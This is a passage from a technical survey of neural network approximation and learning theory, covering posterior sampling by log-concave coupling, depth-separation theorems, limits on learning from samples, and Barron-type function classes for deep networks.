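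Ordinary training that uses the same example twice can have a similar effect. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* proves that a version of stochastic gradient descent can learn any fixed polynomial of one direction this way from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the information exponent. Alex Damian, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, Jason Lee and Joan Bruna accordingly proposed the generative exponent in 2024, defined as the smallest information exponent reachable by first transforming the labels.

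With several hidden directions, the order of discovery matters. In the target

w₁ · x + (w₁ · x)(w₂ · x),

the product has degree 2, but the first term reveals w₁, and once the network has found w₁, the product provides a signal of degree 1 for w₂. Without the first term, the network would have to start from a signal of degree 2. Damian, Lee and Bruna extended the generative exponent to several directions in 2025. If the largest such step has exponent k, about d^(k/2) examples are enough to find all the directions, or about d if that is larger, and methods based on low-degree polynomials cannot do with fewer. The method that achieves this uses eigenvectors of specially constructed averages, so it is not gradient descent.

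These results identify a part of Barron's class that is learnable in polynomial time, and unlike the kernel theory, they allow the network to adapt its units. But their assumptions are narrow. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of relevant directions stays fixed as d grows, and many of the proofs require the hidden weights to be trained before the output weights.

### Sampling the weights instead of optimizing them

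Barron returned to the computational question with Curtis McDonald. No known optimizer provably finds the best-fitting network in polynomial time in their setting, so they draw networks at random from a distribution that favors good fits and average the networks' predictions.

The output weights are fixed at V/n or −V/n, where V is the total output weight, and the absolute values of each unit's input weights add up to at most 1. Before seeing the data, all such input weights are equally likely. This uniform distribution is the prior. The posterior multiplies it by

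exp(−(β/2) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))²),

where the inverse temperature β determines how strongly the examples count. With β = 0 the data have no effect, and as β grows the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting networks.

Standard random-walk methods can sample quickly from a density that is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward everywhere, so it has no separate peaks. The posterior is not log-concave because, for instance, swapping two units turns one peak into another. McDonald and Barron get around this with an auxiliary variable. The idea works for a single weight w whose density has two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two normal densities with variance 1, centred at −1.3 and 1.3. Let ξ be w plus independent normal noise of variance 1.

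- The density of ξ is a mixture of two normal densities with variance 2. It is log-concave because 1.3² = 1.69 is less than 2.
- Given ξ, the logarithm of the density of w has an extra term −(ξ − w)²/2, which lowers its curvature by 1. Without this term, the curvature is at most 1.69 − 1 = 0.69, so the conditional density is log-concave as well.

One can therefore draw ξ first and then draw w given ξ, and both steps are easy. The resulting w has exactly the original two-peaked distribution. With the peaks at −2 and 2, no choice of noise makes both steps easy, because the second step would need noise with a variance of at most 1/3 and the first a variance of at least 3.

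For a network, McDonald and Barron introduce one auxiliary variable ξᵢₖ for every example i and unit k, equal to aₖ · Xᵢ plus noise. The upward curvature in the log-posterior comes from the curvature of the activation function, and it is at most of order β/n in each of these directions, so noise with a variance of order n/β cancels it. The auxiliary variables are themselves log-concave if the weights vary little enough once the auxiliary variables are given. In high dimension the prior already confines each weight to a range of about 1/d, and McDonald and Barron prove that the variation is small enough when

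nd ≥ A(βN)²,

where A depends on V and the range of the data. (They also restrict the auxiliary variables to a very likely region and require a smooth activation function, such as a hyperbolic tangent or a squared ReLU.)

This condition is demanding. A second one limits n to roughly βN divided by a logarithm, so the number of inputs has to be large. With β = 1, 10,000 examples and A = 1, the network can have at most about 450 units, and the theorem then needs about 220,000 inputs. The true A is above 100 even for V = 1. McDonald and Barron note that one can always raise d by repeating every input many times without changing the functions the network can compute. But if each input appears L times, the typical size of its combined weight under the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, so the prior increasingly favors networks that ignore their inputs.

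The alternative is to lower β, but then the examples may have too little influence on the posterior. McDonald proves in the doctoral thesis *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2025) that posterior averages have an excess squared error of order ((log d)/N)^(1/4). The theorem uses a prior on a grid of weights, n of order (N/log d)^(1/4) and β of order ((log d)/N)^(1/4). For 100 inputs and 17 million examples, with constants set to one, this gives 44 units and β ≈ 0.023, so nd is about 4,400, whereas (βN)² is about 150 billion. McDonald and Barron say that they "were not able to combine statistical risk control and polynomial-time sampling simultaneously".

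They conjecture that nd of order βN would be enough for fast sampling. In the example, that would still require about 90 times as many parameters. With 17 million examples, though, the two conditions would meet at roughly 13,000 inputs. The theorems would still concern different priors, because sampling from a grid this way requires a much finer grid than the error bound allows.

The earlier paper *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) applied the method to one unit at a time. The thesis develops this greedy version further and improves the exponent in its error bound from ¼ to ⅓. The work on sampling all the units together appeared in *Mathematical Statistics and Learning* in 2026. In it, McDonald and Barron again prove that sampling is fast but do not bound the prediction error.

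The lattice results limit how far anyone can close this gap. The periodic neuron's variation norm grows only polynomially in d. If posterior sampling were guaranteed to be accurate for every target in time polynomial in N, d and V, it could learn the periodic neuron from noisy labels. That would give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP, which would contradict the lattice assumption. A guarantee for a fixed V, or one that allows the running time to grow quickly with V, would not contradict it.

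## 2016 to 2026: deeper networks, and why easy approximation still does not give easy learning

A network with several hidden layers feeds the outputs of each layer into the next. Some functions that need exponentially many units in a single hidden layer need only a few when the network has more layers. Whether anyone can learn these functions is again a separate question, and for the simplest example, gradient descent provably fails. (Many papers count the output as a layer, so their "three-layer" networks have two hidden layers.)

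### Folding a triangle wave

Let T(x) be 2x for x between 0 and ½, and 2(1 − x) for x between ½ and 1. Two ReLU units compute this tent:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) applies T repeatedly. For example, starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, and as x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) covers it again in reverse. The graph of any function applied after T therefore appears twice, at half its width, with the second copy mirrored. Each further application of T doubles the number of peaks, so m applications produce 2^(m−1) peaks. Each application adds one hidden layer with two units, so the network has 2m hidden units in total.

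| Applications of T | Peaks | Units in the deep network | Units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 512 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

The last column grows so fast because each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer bends the output at only one point. Settling for an approximation doesn't help much. With n units, the output has at most n + 1 straight pieces, and each piece crosses the height ½ at most once, so the output stays on one side of ½ over at most n + 2 stretches. The wave alternates between 0 and 1 at 2^m evenly spaced points, so within each stretch the network is on the wrong side of ½ at about every other point. This makes at least (2^m − n − 2)/2 mistakes. For m = 20, a hidden layer with 100,000 units is wrong at at least 45% of the points, which is hardly better than random guessing.

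Adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this to show that a deep network can need far fewer units than a shallower one. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. For k below 13, the theorem shows no saving in units because 3k³ + 12 is larger than 2^k.

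This example has only one input, so the curse of dimensionality does not arise. The folded wave is a jagged version of a cosine whose frequency doubles with every layer. The cosine's Barron constant doubles too, and here a large constant does mean that a single-hidden-layer network needs many units.

### Radial functions of many inputs

In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir construct an approximately radial function of d inputs that a small network with two hidden layers can express. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of units exponential in d to bring the error in approximating this function below a certain constant. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and step activations, with a specially chosen input distribution.

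Two hidden layers are enough because a radial function depends only on x₁² + … + x_d². The first layer approximates each square with units that use a single input, and the second approximates a function of their sum. The number of ReLU units this takes is proportional to the function's slope divided by the allowed error, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes, and the same is true of step units. Barron had proposed supplying the squares as extra inputs, which would replace the first layer.

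In a network with a single hidden layer, all of a unit's frequencies lie on the line through its weight vector. Weighting the error by the input distribution blurs that line into a tube. A radial function that oscillates fast has its frequencies spread evenly over large spheres, and in high dimension a tube covers very little of a sphere. With 100 inputs, a tube half as wide as the sphere covers less than one part in 10³⁰ of it, so the network needs an enormous number of units to cover a substantial share.

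In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016), Itay Safran and Shamir extended the result to a more natural target, a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. About d² such functions add up to the one that Eldan and Shamir used. If one hidden layer of moderate size could approximate each of them accurately, then one could also approximate the sum, which Eldan and Shamir had ruled out. But the argument requires a squared error of order 1/d⁴ for each function, or 10⁻⁸ for 100 inputs with the constant set to one. The theorem does not rule out that a single hidden layer of moderate size is accurate enough for most purposes.

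### What gradient descent needs from a shallow network

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that results of this kind provide "solid theoretical justification for the use of deep architectures". They justify deep architectures only if training finds the deep networks. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved that training does not find them for the folded wave. It also proved a general theorem that if gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target, a much shallower network must be able to approximate that target at least weakly, meaning slightly better than always predicting zero.

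The theorem considers a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, …, such as waves with more and more folds, under these conditions:

- The inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the number of inputs, d, stays fixed.
- The deep network has a polynomial number of parameters, starts from standard random values and has smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.
- Training takes polynomially many steps and uses the exact gradient, averaged over the whole input distribution. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)g(x)), where g is the network's output.
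- The shallow network has two hidden layers of ReLUs, and its width may grow slightly faster than any polynomial.

The proof shows that the gradient is tiny if no shallow network can predict the target f better than zero does. While the outputs are small, the derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight θ is −E[f(x) ∂g(x)/∂θ], which is the correlation between f and ∂g/∂θ with its sign reversed. At a standard random start, ∂g/∂θ is a function of x with moderate slope, and for fixed d, a shallow network can approximate any such function. If ∂g/∂θ had a noticeable correlation with f, the shallow network that approximates it would too, and a small multiple of that network would predict f better than zero does. This would contradict the assumption, so every component of the gradient is tiny. The weights barely move, so they are still close to the start at the next step, and the same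 argument applies again.

Suppose the wave's label switches between 1 and −1 every 2^(−m), and let h be any function of one input with slope at most L. The correlation between h and the label is at most L/2^(m+1), because h changes by at most L × 2^(−m) between corresponding points in neighboring intervals, so the contributions from the two intervals nearly cancel. With m = 50 and L = 10, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, although a network with 50 hidden layers and 100 units represents the wave. Malach and colleagues argue that rescaling the gradient to a fixed length does not solve the problem, because a gradient this small is practically zero on a computer with finite precision.

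These conditions exclude stochastic gradient descent, which can imitate any polynomial-time learner on a suitably designed network. The targets the theorem rules out have either slopes exponential in d or jumps. The theorem also does not apply to the radial functions above, because their number of inputs grows and a single hidden layer seems able to approximate them weakly. Malach and colleagues left open whether deeper networks can learn those functions to any desired accuracy.

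They do give one example with a growing number of inputs. The inputs are pairs of random bits, and the target is the parity of the number of pairs, among a hidden subset, in which both bits are 1. Two hidden layers represent it easily. The first has a unit ReLU(x + z − 1) for each relevant pair (x, z), which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, and the second computes the parity of the total. With 50 relevant pairs this takes about 100 units. When the hidden subset includes a fixed share of the pairs, one hidden layer of polynomial size cannot approximate the function even weakly. No efficient statistical query algorithm, which sees only averages over the data, can learn the family, even if it returns a network with two hidden layers. Malach and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every sufficiently rich family that one hidden layer cannot approximate. (The family has to be rich,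 because an algorithm that always returns the same function "learns" that function.)

More generally, they prove that a statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn a family of targets weakly if and only if there is a polynomial-size list of fixed features whose weighted sums approximate every member weakly. The list may depend on the family and the input distribution, but not on the individual target. A network can still gain from adapting its units, since weak approximation is far from accurate prediction, but only if such a list exists.

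In this sense, learning a function requires that a simpler model can approximate it, not only the model being trained. This is not sufficient, because ordinary gradient training fails on hidden parities that a single hidden layer can represent. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm learns every ReLU network with two hidden layers from Gaussian examples, even when the labels have no noise, provided that learning with rounding, a cryptographic problem about rounded linear equations, takes more than quasi-polynomial time.

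### Fast approximation, slow sampling

Unlimited computing time would remove these obstacles, but a learner might still have too little data. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers all the functions on the unit cube that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate α, meaning that for every W, some network with at most W nonzero weights is within W^(−α) of the function everywhere on the cube. If α is 10, a network needs only 7% more weights to halve this error.

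One might expect W weights to require about W function values, so that N values would give an error of about N^(−α). This holds for polynomials. If a function has r bounded derivatives, a method that uses only N function values can match the rate of the best polynomial with N coefficients, N^(−r/d). *Approximation of Functions* (2026), a survey of sampling methods, reports that for many classical function classes, practical sampling is often nearly as accurate as the theoretical optimum.

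For the network classes the loss is enormous. Measure the error in L^p, the p-th root of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|^p, so that p = 2 gives the square root of the squared error. However large α is, no method that uses N exact function values can guarantee an error that falls faster than about

N^(−1/p − 1/d),

or N^(−1/d) for the largest error anywhere. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved the limit for the largest error, and a weaker one for p = 2. Grohs and colleagues sharpened the latter in 2025 and extended it to every p. Both results require that the class allow at least two hidden layers.

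The proof hides a narrow spike between the sample points.

1. Around each of the N points, draw a cube of side ½N^(−1/d). Together these cubes fill at most 2^(−d) of the volume. A spike of the same width, placed at random, therefore usually misses every point. With 10 inputs and a million points, a cube of side 0.126 misses them all in at least 99.9% of positions.
2. Two hidden layers can build such a spike cheaply. Give each input its own tent of height 1, add the d tents, subtract d − 1 and apply a ReLU. The result is positive only where every tent is positive, and it takes 3d + 1 units.
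3. At all N points, the spike, its negative and the zero function have the same value, zero. The method must return the same answer for all three, so for either the spike or its negative, its error is at least as large as the spike itself.

A spike of height 1 fills a fraction of the cube proportional to 1/N, so its L^p size is of order N^(−1/p). The other factor in the limit comes from the height, because a tall, narrow spike may not belong to the class. In the version of Grohs and colleagues, each weight is at most 1 in size, so a steep slope takes many weights. Copying a signal into many units and adding up the copies multiplies its slope, which can reach about W^⌊L/2⌋ with W weights in L layers, counting the output layer. Networks with fewer weights cannot make the spike, so it belongs to the class only if the zero function is already within about W^(−α) of it. Together, these limits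 allow a spike of width δ, where δ is about N^(−1/d), to have a height of about δ^(α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋)). This height is close to δ when α is large, and greater depth permits taller spikes. If the number of layers is unlimited, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the largest error need not fall as any power of N.

The argument does not depend on computing time and applies to every algorithm, including those that use weight decay, more layers, better optimizers or random sample points. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that, for a fixed network with P parameters and hyperbolic tangent activation, almost any 2P + 1 sample points determine an approximation that is nearly the best for that network. But the paper points out that guaranteeing a maximum error of ε over the ReLU classes still takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples.

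### Why Barron's sample bounds survive

Barron's 1994 sample bound gives a squared error of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for targets with a fixed constant. The spikes are consistent with this bound, because squaring the limit for p = 2 gives N^(−1 − 2/d), which falls much faster than N^(−1/2). A spike that covers one part in N of the cube can greatly increase the largest error while hardly affecting the average.

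Barron's class also contains spikes. Shrinking a smooth bump to width δ multiplies its Barron constant by 1/δ, so if its height shrinks in proportion to δ, the constant stays the same. With δ of order N^(−1/d), the argument above shows that no method can guarantee a largest error that falls faster than N^(−1/d) on Barron's class either, so the favorable bounds depend on measuring the average error.

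For 10 inputs, α = 10 and two hidden layers, the different rates imply the following:

| To halve | One needs |
|---|---|
| The approximation error of the network | 7% more weights |
| The limit on the largest error from function values | 2,048 times as many values |
| The limit on the squared error from function values | 1.8 times as many values |
| Barron's bound on the squared error | 4 times as many examples |

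Grohs and Voigtlaender also prove that some method achieves a slow rate that does not depend on the dimension. Its squared error is about N^(−α/(α+1)), which is N^(−0.91) for α = 10, but they do not show that the method runs efficiently. They conclude that deep learning is a poor choice when a problem needs high accuracy everywhere and all one knows is that networks approximate the target well. Knowing more about the target could matter, since a real target may have further structure that rules out hidden spikes. Grohs and colleagues left open whether the term 1/d in the limit on the L^p error can be removed. They also proved that the limit becomes N^(−1/p) when the inputs are themselves functions, such as whole signals.

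### Barron-type classes for deep networks

If depth helps with fast waves, a Fourier condition for deep networks should penalize high frequencies less than Barron's does. Song, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, replace the factor |ω| in the Barron constant with a logarithm and require only that

∫ log₂(2 + |ω|₁) |f̂(ω)| dω

be finite, with frequencies measured in cycles. As in Jones's result for waves, their proof averages waves drawn at random. Repeated tents then build each wave from ReLUs, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of its frequency. Stacking these pieces gives a network with only d + 4 units per layer.

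To guarantee a squared error of 0.01 for a cosine with 1,000 cycles on the unit interval, the deep-network bound requires about 1.5 million layers of five units, or 7.3 million units. The improved version of Barron's bound requires almost a billion units in one layer. Both numbers are far too high, since tens of thousands of evenly spaced steps would achieve the same error. But the deep-network bound grows only with the logarithm of the frequency, while Barron's grows with its square.

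Song and colleagues also cite an intermediate result by Liao and Ming. If the integral of (1 + |ω|₁^s)|f̂(ω)| is finite, a network with L layers of width n reaches an unsquared error of order n^(−sL), as long as sL is at most ½. More layers can make up for a weaker condition on the target, but they do not improve the rate beyond Barron's.

If we know only how smooth a target is, the gain is small. A function is sure to be in the new class if it has slightly more than d/2 square-integrable derivatives, compared with about 1 + d/2 for Barron's class. With 100 inputs, the requirement falls from about 51 derivatives to about 50.

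Song and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of the new class is of order √(d/N) and conclude that its functions "can be efficiently learned". Their conclusion is correct for the amount of data needed, at least for a moderate constant, but not for the amount of computation. The class contains the cosine in an unknown direction, which is hard to learn from noisy labels if the lattice assumption holds. It also contains the folded triangle wave, whose constant is only about m/2 after m folds.

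Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, show that a single hidden layer can fail on a physical problem even with infinitely many units. They model a thin elastic sheet whose energy depends on how much it stretches, bends and folds. With suitable conditions at the edge, folding along a circle lowers the energy. But functions with a finite variation norm can fold only along whole straight lines, so their energy stays at least a fixed amount above the lowest possible. A deeper network can make the circular fold by applying a ReLU to x₁² + x₂² minus a constant. However, for a large class of energies that depend only on a function and its slope, they prove that a single hidden layer can come as close as desired to the lowest energy that any function of bounded slope achieves.

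Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, starts from the random draw instead of the Fourier transform. For one hidden layer, consider all the distributions of units whose average is exactly f, and let B² be the smallest possible variance of one draw. The best expected squared error with n units is then exactly B²/n. Welper extends this identity to several layers. If layer l has n_l units, the expected loss is

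B₁²/n₁ + B₂²/n₂ + …,

plus smaller terms, where B_l² is again a variance, weighted by how strongly the loss reacts to changes in that layer. The rate is no better than for one hidden layer, but the formula shows where additional units would help most. Suppose B₁² = 9, B₂² = 1 and there are 400 units to distribute. An equal split gives 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05, while 300 units in the first layer and 100 in the second give 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.

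Welper also proves that at a local minimum of the expected loss, nearly all the units in a layer contribute equally to its variance. A unit that contributes far more than the others shows where to add units, and one that contributes far less is a candidate for removal. But the theorem doesn't show that training reaches a local minimum, and Welper notes that gradient flow on the distribution of units need not converge to one.
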